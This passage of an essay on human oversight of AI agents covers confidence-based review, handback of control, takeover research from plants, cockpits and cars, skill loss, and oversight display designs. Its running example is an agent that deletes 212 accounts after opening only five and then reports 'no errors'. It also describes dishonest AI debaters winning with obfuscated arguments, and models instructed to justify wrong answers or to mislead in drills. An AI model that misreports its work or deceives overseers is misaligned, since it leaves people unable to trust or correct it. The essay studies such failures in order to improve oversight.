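GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to meet the same target. Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to the cases it got wrong. Using the formula, we can calculate that Sonnet 5 was about 84% accurate on the cases it kept, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

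Both review rates look high for a target so close to the systems' unaided accuracy because Chatrath and colleagues included a safety margin. They chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases so that accuracy would still meet the target on the second half. By a rough calculation, reviewers who picked cases at random would have had to read about 48% of them to reach 81% with either system. Using stated confidence to select cases therefore reduced the share needing review by about 19 percentage points with Sonnet 5 but only about nine with GPT-5.4.

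Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the point, but across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12). How finely a system grades its confidence also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

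The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, since nobody reviewed the cases. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. People fixed only 39% of the silent defects in the programming experiment, so 90% may be optimistic for reviewers who start from a plausible wrong answer. The assumption also caps reliability at 90%, however good the AI is. To reach 85% reliability, which is still low for medical work, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person.

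### Clustered errors and the return of autonomy

All of these methods decide about finished answers, mostly one case at a time. But during a long run, one error can lead to another. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location and, three minutes later, wrongly reported that part of the project's setup was missing. An overseer who had noticed the failed attempt might reasonably have trusted that report less.

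The handback rule can account for this by letting p depend on recent events. Suppose p is normally 2%, each error adds six percentage points, and the addition halves every ten steps. With a late warning (q = 0.9), a handback normally saves $2 and costs $5. Right after an error, p is 8% and the handback saves $8. Ten steps later, p has fallen to 5% and the handback breaks even.

Yan and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind. At any moment, either a human directs the work with AI assistance or the AI works autonomously. The model counts two kinds of incident: false beliefs about the project, and actions that are invalid or not allowed. In the simulations, the rate of each kind is

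rate = baseline + (1 − e) × effect of past incidents

where e, between 0 and 1, is the effort that goes into checking. The effect of an incident fades with time. Full effort stops past incidents from causing new ones, but the baseline remains. Human direction costs more, and the model also charges for checking, unstable progress and each transfer of control.

Control changes hands only if the expected value of the other mode exceeds that of the current one by more than the transfer fee, which is 0.20 in the simulations. The rate of switching, from 0 up to a maximum of 4 per unit of time, is

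(value of other mode − value of current mode − 0.20) / 0.30

If autonomy becomes more valuable than human direction by 0.5, the switching rate is 1, so control would pass back to the AI after an average of one unit of time in a project that lasts eight. Because the penalty for switching applies in both directions, control stays where it is when the two modes are about equally good, which prevents constant switching. Autonomy tends to resume after a quiet period, as the effect of past incidents fades. The exact formula requires knowing everything about the simulated project, but the researchers also trained a policy that saw only the recorded incidents and other observable information. This policy came close to the same results and did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout.

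The simulation results depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. For projects that began under AI control, the human was in charge 46% of the time in the standard setting. This share fell to 1% when past incidents had half as much effect and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human direction from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. A company would need to estimate these quantities for its own agents before using the model to decide how much supervision to pay for.

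The researchers tested on real data whether errors cluster. They identified errors in 163 coding-agent sessions and compared two ways of predicting them in 78 held-back sessions containing 52 errors. One used only background information, such as the project and elapsed time, while the other also used earlier errors. Including earlier errors improved predictions of when errors would occur, raising the log likelihood by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the observed data about 21% more likely per error. Earlier errors also improved predictions in a second dataset of 950 agent runs.

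This evidence is modest because only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one error, the error labels were provisional, and an earlier test on 26 sessions did not show a clear improvement in timing. Clustering also doesn't establish that one error causes another, since a difficult task could produce several errors independently. In that case, handing control back after an error would still make sense because p would be high, but checking would not break the chain as it does in the model. The risk would also last as long as the difficult part of the task, so ten minutes without an error would be a weaker reason to let the agent resume.

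Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. In the deletion run, the first sign might be a customer's complaint that evening. Until then, the record would show no incident, and the agent would appear to have earned more autonomy. They leave delayed detection for later work, but note that it could let incidents build up before anyone takes over and make continuous supervision more valuable.

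## How well can someone take over after following events through summaries?

An overseer who takes over from an agent must act on what she understands at that moment. In the handback rule, q is the probability that she fails to prevent the loss. With the earlier figures (a 2% chance of error, a $1,000 loss and $5 for her involvement), a handback is worth its cost only if q is below 75%. The closest evidence on q comes from people who supervised industrial plants, aircraft and cars and then suddenly had to control them.

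### Why watching is poor preparation

Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, uses this habit to explain why sudden takeovers go badly. Operators in control keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have worked out from the readings, rather than the raw readings themselves, and these take time to build up. Someone who has to act at once can therefore use only a minimum of information.

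Suppose the overseer takes over the deletion run just before the agent deletes the 212 accounts. She can see on the screen that 212 accounts are selected, but not that the agent opened only five of them. If she had selected the accounts herself, she would know which ones she had doubts about.

Lack of practice makes taking over harder. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A formerly skilled operator who has spent months monitoring may overshoot too. He then can't easily tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action. Something is usually wrong when he has to take over, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

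Automation can also hide a problem until it is hard to recover from. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the crew noticed nothing until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. An AI agent that keeps retrying a failing command until some version works has a similar effect, because the summary may well read "completed". Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor themselves for unusual corrections.

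Asking people to pay more attention does not help much. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Plants tried to make operators pay attention by having them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An overseer who had to tick a box beside every summary could presumably tick it without taking in the summary.

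Bainbridge's advice on takeovers depends on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while a person works out what is happening, that person can handle the shutdown. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Many agent runs belong in the first group, since a company can stop an agent between steps at little cost.

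### What happens when the aid fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, took over different amounts of the decision-making and then failed. People with lower situation awareness made slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was that people shifted from active to passive processing, following decisions instead of working them out.

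That explanation is relevant to summaries because reading one is a passive way to follow events. But the experiment doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions. People who have just been handed a task may also be slow because they are out of practice.

Kaber and Endsley divided control more finely. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many to eliminate all of them, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers split the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each part to the student, the computer or both. This gave ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control passed to the student for one minute at three unpredictable moments. In the other two, the simulation froze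 three times for SAGAT questions.

Students handled considerably more boxes when they planned and the computer helped carry out their choices than when they did everything themselves. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated strategies together, perhaps because considering a second set of options added work.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that having the computer carry out tasks helped people most while everything worked, but that they recovered worse when the automation failed. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, reports that recovery was slowest when people could queue up tasks for the computer in advance. This looks a lot like giving an AI agent a list of jobs and coming back later, where the person chose every job but stopped following the work.

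### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Many researchers expect that more automation generally improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them had worked on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supported it.

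The meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and compared that ranking with people's results using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. The second column covers only experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids that also helped choose an action.

| Correlation with the degree of automation | All experiments | From analysing to choosing |
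|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after the aid failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Not given |

The figure of −0.90 is the main evidence that recovery suffers most once an aid starts choosing actions. Six experiments compared aids that chose actions with aids that did not, but judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of them measured recovery, and the same three researchers ran both. The other figures are also rough, because two conditions got different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. A large effect therefore counted no more than a small one, and a real effect in a small experiment could count as none. For situation awareness, five of 11 experiments found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

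Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of these experiments used simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 had participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after the aid failed. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and more automation made no difference to how they coped.

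Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off among professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear operating crews carried out test procedures in a full-scale plant simulator. The experiment compared manual work with three increasing degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness went up.

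Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid, and here the aid kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. An aid that helps people manage faults might naturally make them better at managing a faulty valve. They also object to the measure of awareness. Crews had to judge how important various readings were in a given situation, which a well-trained operator could do without knowing whether a particular valve was open or closed. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

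The objection about the valve seems to me the strongest one, and it limits what each side has established. The nuclear experiment is decent evidence that a working aid doesn't necessarily worsen experienced people's response to trouble in the plant. It provides little evidence about what they would do if the aid gave them a wrong step. The meta-analysis does cover aids that fail, but mostly with students who had recently learned the task. The two sides have only one experiment on professionals who lose their aid, which tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers therefore goes too far, but so would a firm prediction that experienced overseers will recover badly. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

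Another study of realistic work mildly supports the sceptics. Balfe and colleagues found in *Impact of Automation* that perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases, and that performance varied least between people when automation was highest. But consistent performance isn't necessarily good, and a disruption to the work is different from a failure of the automation.

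For someone overseeing AI agents, the agent is like the valve and the summary is like the procedure aid. If an agent deletes the wrong accounts and the summary shows the mistake, the overseer is in the same position as the nuclear crews, because something has failed but her aid still works. In the deletion run, the agent made a mistake and the summary read "no errors", so both failed at the same time.

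It is also unclear which side of the boundary she is on. Her summary only analyses information, which would put her in the safer group. But the agent has already chosen and taken the actions, so she has missed the practice in choosing that the meta-analysis suggests is protective. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar difficulty in aviation. Several airlines gave their pilots a set of automation levels in a fixed order, then later dropped it because pilots switch features on independently, in combinations that don't fit that order.

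### After the hands are back on the wheel

Driving research measures how long people need to take over, which the plant experiments mostly do not. Drivers take longer to respond to a critical event when the car has been driving itself than when they have been driving. Schwarz's paper on takeover warnings cites data suggesting that a driver in a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and up to 40 before the car is fully steady again. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 400 metres in 15 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40.

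An evaluation that measured only how quickly the driver touched the wheel would therefore miss much of the danger, as would a company that measured only how quickly its overseers clicked "take over". An overseer who has just learned of the deletion run might restore all 212 accounts at once, including some whose owners had asked for their data to be erased. Her quick response would create another problem, much like that of Bainbridge's operator who overshoots.

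The same thing can happen to pilots over several minutes. Endsley describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered "R" into the flight computer for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer's database used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course. The crew took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes trying to understand what had happened and turned back, but the aircraft was descending the whole time. There is no sign that they realised how close they were to the mountains.

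The flight computer's display showed the route clearly but not the terrain, and the crew solved the problem they could see on it. An overseer who takes over from a summary may likewise correct the error it mentions without asking what else the agent was doing at the time.

How well someone takes over also depends on how noticeable the problem is. In a driving experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, people using automation reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian and a braking car ahead. But they often failed to react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly. Nothing dramatic happens in the first seconds of such a failure, or of most mistakes by software agents.

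Some people don't take over at all. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. If q is that share, a handback in the database example would still be worthwhile, since it would save about $14 and cost $5. But these people were sitting in the car, and people who have to learn of the danger from a report may fail to take over more often.

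The article also mentions Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position, the "moral crumple zone". Such a person takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact, even if she had no realistic chance of preventing the failure.

### From drivers to readers of reports

Drivers' takeover times don't apply directly to overseers, who could easily need 15 minutes where a driver needs 15 seconds. A driver who looks up can see most of what she needs on the road ahead, and she has to understand only the last few seconds. An overseer who looks up from a summary sees a log of several thousand lines and may have to reconstruct three hours of work, some of which the agent has already undone or overwritten.

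Unlike a driver taking back control on a motorway, an overseer can usually stop the agent while she reads. She may still judge its work badly. In the programming experiment, participants failed to fix 61% of silent defects even though the agent had already finished. With that value of q, the handback saves $7.80 on average and costs $5.

The gap between responding and understanding does seem to carry over. It appears in plants, cockpits and cars, although they require very different skills. A company could measure it for its own overseers by staging handbacks on copies of old runs. It would record when each person first acted, when she could correctly answer questions about what the agent had done and would do next, and whether she prevented the loss. Repeating this with pauses of one, five and 15 minutes would show how fast q falls, and so how long an agent should wait.

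Results from older automation may even be too optimistic. Macnamara (2026) notes that the systems in early research on automation bias followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to their input, and developers design many of them to imitate experts. Macnamara suggests that people may therefore be especially prone to favour an AI's information over a person's, even when the AI's is less accurate. An overseer with that tendency might begin a takeover by accepting the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. But an agent may be able to answer her questions, which a 1980s autopilot could not. If it can point to the exact step where it changed the accounts, she might have much less to read.

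### Catching up after an absence

Overseers take over in emergencies, but also when they return from lunch or from another urgent case and have to find out what happened while they were away. At 1,000 runs per eight-hour day, about 125 finish during an hour's absence.

An overseer who has been away can catch up on a particular run by replaying it quickly. At 20 times normal speed, an hour of work takes three minutes. She would see everything in order, which could help her understand why the agent did something, but she would have to spot the few important events as they went by and remember them until the end. With a list of what has changed since she left, she doesn't have to pick out the events herself, and she can go back to any line. However, a list that compares only the beginning and the end can miss changes that were later reversed. If the agent deleted a table and then restored it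 from an old copy, the list could show no deletion.

Bainbridge's account of what operators carry in their heads suggests that neither current readings nor a list of changes is quite enough for someone taking over. The operator who arrives early also wants predictions. For the deletion run, a useful catch-up note might therefore read: "212 accounts selected, 5 opened, deletion starts in four minutes, no backup confirmed." The first two items are changes, the third is about the future, and the fourth is something the agent has not established. A log of completed actions would leave out the last two, so whatever writes the note would need the agent's plan as well as its history.

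### Losing the skill

In 1983, Bainbridge worried about out-of-practice operators partly because the problem was still hidden. The people monitoring automated plants at the time were former manual operators, who relied on skills they had learned before automation and that later generations would not have. An experiment with AI suggests that some abilities can decline within weeks.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were genuine. During sessions with an AI chatbot, they were 21% more accurate. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined.

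A drop of that size would matter for a handback. In the database example, if q rose from 50% to 65%, the value of involving the overseer would fall from $10 to $7. If she misjudged her own ability, she wouldn't know to ask for more time.

It is harder to say how much of the drop the chatbot caused. Some of it could reflect boredom or harder headlines in the later weeks, and the study used only about 50 validated news items. A group that judged the same headlines for a month without a chatbot would settle this. Four weeks also seems a short time to lose a skill that people have used for years, so some participants may have stopped trying instead. The researchers classed a fifth of them as "dependency developers", who gradually moved from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. If reduced effort is the main cause, the ability could return quickly once people had to use it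 again, which would be better for an employer than if they had lost the skill.

MIT News also mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. They were trained professionals working with real patients, so their situation is closer to oversight, and boredom with an experiment is a less likely explanation for the decline.

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better later without it than when it gave direct answers, although the questions slowed them down at first. A summary is about as direct as an answer can be. An overseer with 1,000 runs a day can't work through guiding questions about each of them, but she might do so for one or two.

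### Practising by hand

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The Straits Times reports that airlines encourage pilots to fly manually occasionally for the same reason. Practice may help people monitor automation as well as take over from it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that short spells of manual control improved later monitoring.

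Periodic manual work seems to do less for situation awareness. In an experiment reported in *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people alternated between manual and automated control, with the automation on for anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. The share of time under automation had little effect on awareness or main-task performance compared with the level of automation, though it strongly affected workload. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because manual work could keep a person's skills fresh and remind her that the automation can fail, without helping her know what it is doing once she has handed control back.

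The overseer of the 1,000 runs could spend half an hour a day processing refunds and deletions herself with little loss to her reviewing. She could read 75 records instead of 80, which would still cover all 58 flagged runs and leave time for 17 unflagged ones instead of 22. Her chance of finding one of the two serious runs without a flag would fall from 4.6% to 3.6%. Routine refunds would not teach her much about runs that go wrong, so she could also practise on recorded failures, with the agent stopped at the point where a person should have stepped in.

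Bainbridge warned against raising a live system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Several researchers now recommend planting errors to support AI oversight, which is close to what she warned against. A company can avoid some of the loss of trust by telling overseers afterwards which errors it planted, so that they don't count them against the agent. Practice on recorded runs avoids the problem altogether because overseers know it is an exercise, but for the same reason it can't test whether they would have noticed the failure during ordinary work.

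Bainbridge also saw that simulations can't prepare people for specific faults that nobody has thought of. Trainers can only teach general strategies for these, for example by giving people problems that are familiar to the trainer but new to them. In Bainbridge's view, this leads to the last irony of automation, that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to step in.

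## Which ways of presenting information keep overseers informed?

Practice prepares an overseer to deal with failures, and a company can also change her display so that she notices more of them. Researchers have proposed changes that address different losses of understanding, but some of the ones users like best seem to make people worse at finding errors.

### Links to the source

In the simplest design, each statement in a summary links to the passage it came from. An overseer who reads "Removed 212 inactive accounts" could click the sentence to see the deletion command, which lowers the cost of a check. In the earlier example, a $1 check was worth making only if the AI was wrong more than 2.5% of the time. A 25-cent check would be worth making if the AI was wrong more than about 0.6% of the time.

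Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared how well people catch an AI's mistakes when given different supporting material. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, and another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The rest read an explanation by what they were told was "a different AI" that had checked the answer.

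| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. By this estimate, people with the three paragraphs caught at least as many errors as people with the whole article, and they were 13 seconds faster. But they also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9%. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. In most offices, rejecting a right answer would take up some time, since somebody would look at it again.

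The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the supporting material, so the experiment shows how well people check the evidence when they look at it, but not how often they look. In ordinary use, many people won't open the supporting material. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 users of a social science search engine clicked on slightly fewer results when they had an AI summary, though the difference was only descriptive. The physicians with heart-failure summaries relied on the summary alone for about 70% of questions, even though it cited the notes.

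A link also can't show what a summary left out, because there is no sentence to attach it to. Irons and colleagues' examples of errors are all false statements, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland, which a reader can check against the text. In the deletion run, every sentence of the summary could have an accurate link even if the summary never mentioned the customers' recent logins. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working from retrieved passages were faster than people searching the full text, but missed more of the key information.

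A display could use the links between the summary and the log to mark the parts of the log that no sentence in the summary draws on. But in a log of several thousand lines, it would mark nearly every line. Someone would still have to decide which of those lines deserved attention, which is the same judgement the summariser got wrong.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the person has formed her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. In one version, participants chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often in these versions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately,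 though they still followed some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Judging first may make people less willing to follow the AI in general, without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In a later test in 2022, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment on computer-marked cancers, in which people searched before seeing the marks, found a similar drawback. If an overseer's AI is nearly always right, agreeing with it less often could do more harm than good.

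The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they judged first, but they had to read each X-ray anyway. Judging first adds much more work when the AI is supposed to save people the reading. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, but they soon found this inefficient because they were doing all the usual grading and a comparison as well.

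The overseer of the 1,000 runs could randomly choose perhaps ten of the 80 records she reads and judge them before seeing the AI's summary. She would need to start from the log, because the summary omits the logins, and hiding its "no errors" verdict would only keep the verdict from influencing her.

### A second AI as critic or opponent

A second model can read the agent's log and criticise its report, or two models can argue opposite sides in front of the overseer. For the deletion run, a critic might point out that the agent opened only five of the 212 accounts. Such criticism could restore an omitted detail even if the overseer doesn't know where to look, provided the critic has the full record. In the radiology experiment on narrow instructions, a second model did recover the missing findings, but that alone doesn't show that people then judge better.

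People who saw the AI explanation caught only about 40% of the errors, yet they were as confident as the other groups and trusted the AI behind the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the whole article). The "different AI" that wrote the explanations was the same model that had written the answers, instructed to justify them. For some wrong answers it instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. The experiment is therefore a poor test of an honest critic, but it does show what can happen when people believe that a second AI has checked something and it mostly agrees. A critic that misses the same errors as the agent would agree just as readily.

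A company might not notice the damage, because overall accuracy fell by only five points, which was not statistically significant. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those with the AI explanation would be right about 97% of the time and those with the whole article just over 90%. People with the explanation would score higher because they would accept nearly every right answer, but they would also let through more than twice as many errors.

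Debate is meant to deal with one-sidedness. Two models defend different answers, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person with less knowledge decides who is right. In early tests, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results with longer debates between human experts about stories the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who might be defending the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing from one.

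These gains are relative to a single adviser who may be misleading, which is a low standard. For an overseer, the more important comparison is with what she would find by reading the relevant part of the log herself for the same amount of time. Debate also assumes that one side is right, and GPT-5-mini's paired suggestions could mislead people when both were wrong. If both models missed the customers' logins, they could argue at length about whether the deletion command was efficient.

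The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still treats it as an open question whether people can tell which of two strong models is right. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes earlier experiments in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, which are long and have hard-to-find flaws. Cross-examination was proposed as a remedy for the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments have not used it. AISI also lists a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, which has theoretical support as a defense against obfuscated arguments but has not been tested with human participants.

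A compromise that takes fewer resources is to have one model argue both for and against an answer. Irons and colleagues report that such explanations have shown promise in fact-checking and may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

### Planted test cases

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. It notifies the screener afterwards that the item was fictional. This practice, called threat image projection, makes targets more common, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare ones. It also produces hits and misses that can be scored, because the right answer is known for each inserted image.

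*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's output worse and watches whether the user notices. In the paper's example, a medical student asks which disorder goes with a wide splitting of the second heart sound. The right answer is a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, but the investigator has instructed the model to mislead, so it argues convincingly for a narrowed aortic valve. Students pass if they report the mistake. Otherwise they get a warning, then a training course if they keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change how it uses the AI.

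Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The drills are riskier, since a doctor who misses a planted error may treat a patient based on it. An investigator must therefore be able to stop the drill before it does harm, keep it away from emergencies, and repair any damage afterwards. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for nuclear command. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. The paper is a proposal supported by argument and hypothetical examples.

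A failed drill doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because a student who doesn't know the heart sound would have failed without the AI too. To tell ignorance from over-reliance, the investigator would have to give similar problems to the same people, or to similar people, with no AI.

Drills also need time to measure how well one person catches errors. If a company plants one error a day among the records an overseer reads and she catches 14 out of 20 in a month, her true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If she kept catching 70% for a year, the range would narrow to roughly 64% to 76%. The drills would take up one in 80 of her readings.

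Planting known failures among the runs that the flagging system checks may be more useful. Suppose the company adds five copies of old runs, altered to contain failures, to each day's 1,000 runs, and after a month the system has flagged 80 of the 100 planted cases. Its sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Random audits of unflagged runs took a year to give a rough estimate of sensitivity, though only the audits can turn up failures that nobody has thought of.

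### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people understand the AI-produced work they are responsible for, whereas planted errors test whether people notice a problem. Their proposal is meant for the leading AI companies, where AI writes at least three quarters of new code. One Anthropic employee described having days when they had no idea what they had been working on.

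An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The team then gets short notice of a meeting that resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but must answer in their own words. They need a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and reasonable familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field knows. Knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer on each important point.

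The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions and the rollback of earlier releases. The team can appeal, and individuals are not supposed to suffer for a bad result.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Even if all 17 audited projects pass, about one in six of the company's projects could still be poorly understood.

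Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for code with traces of AI use and to 46% for other code. They read this as a sign of declining attention. However, regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the comment rate by the amount of code suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over much more code. The calculation is rough because it combines medians with pooled rates, but it points to overload more than carelessness. An audit would detect either problem, but the remedy for overload is more reviewers or less code.

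Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. Such audits would be hard to carry out because auditors need expert knowledge and months of access, which few independent organisations can supply. The promise that nobody will be blamed may also be hard to keep when one team's failure delays a release that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

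A small version would be easy to try with the overseer of the 1,000 runs. Twice a week, a colleague could pick a run she had approved the day before and ask her what the agent did, what it failed to check and what would happen next. This resembles a SAGAT test, but without freezing her work. Knowing she might be questioned could also make her read more carefully. In the hiring experiment, a notice about legal responsibility had no such effect, but here she would regularly have to explain herself to someone who knew the record.

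### Stating doubts, gaps and disagreements

Summaries can omit doubts as easily as facts. A display could state how sure the AI is, which information it did not have, and where its sources conflict. Some of these statements are harder to get right than others. A simple program can take a count such as "5 of 212 accounts opened" from the log, so the count doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work. A confidence score usually does, and agents are often overconfident. To report that two notes disagree, the summariser has to read both and recognise that the difference matters. The physicians rated the heart-failure summaries lowest on this.

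Some evidence suggests that stating doubt helps. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which first-person hedging by an AI lowered people's trust and made their answers more accurate. But the list of requirements in the third Magentic-UI study still gave people false confidence, even though it could mark an item as unknown.

The main drawback is repetition. If agents leave something unverified in 600 of the day's 1,000 runs, putting a notice on all 600 hardly narrows the search, and the overseer will learn to skip the notices. The company could limit them to gaps that affect an irreversible step, such as a deletion without a confirmed backup. It would then depend on a list of such steps, which, like any list of approvals, could leave one out.

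### What domain experts asked for

The workshops by Faas and colleagues had 12 participants, computer scientists and psychologists, in four groups of three. After overseeing the AI's marks, they designed their ideal display on paper. All four groups wanted ways to sort or filter the answers to focus on the important ones. Three groups asked for certainty scores, and a member of the fourth wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. Participants also asked for explanations, accuracy figures and highlighting of the parts of an answer that had determined its mark.

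Participants also asked for changes to the job itself. They said the layout of the answers drew them back into grading, so two groups left out the button for accepting each mark and kept only one for finishing the task. This would save time, but any mark that nobody looked at would stand, much like the runs that the overseer never opens. Participants also wanted contact with other overseers, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers. Two groups gave the AI a character, one a chatbot with a human name and the other a penguin that danced when a student did well. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like AI could make people feel more connected to it but may also increase bias.

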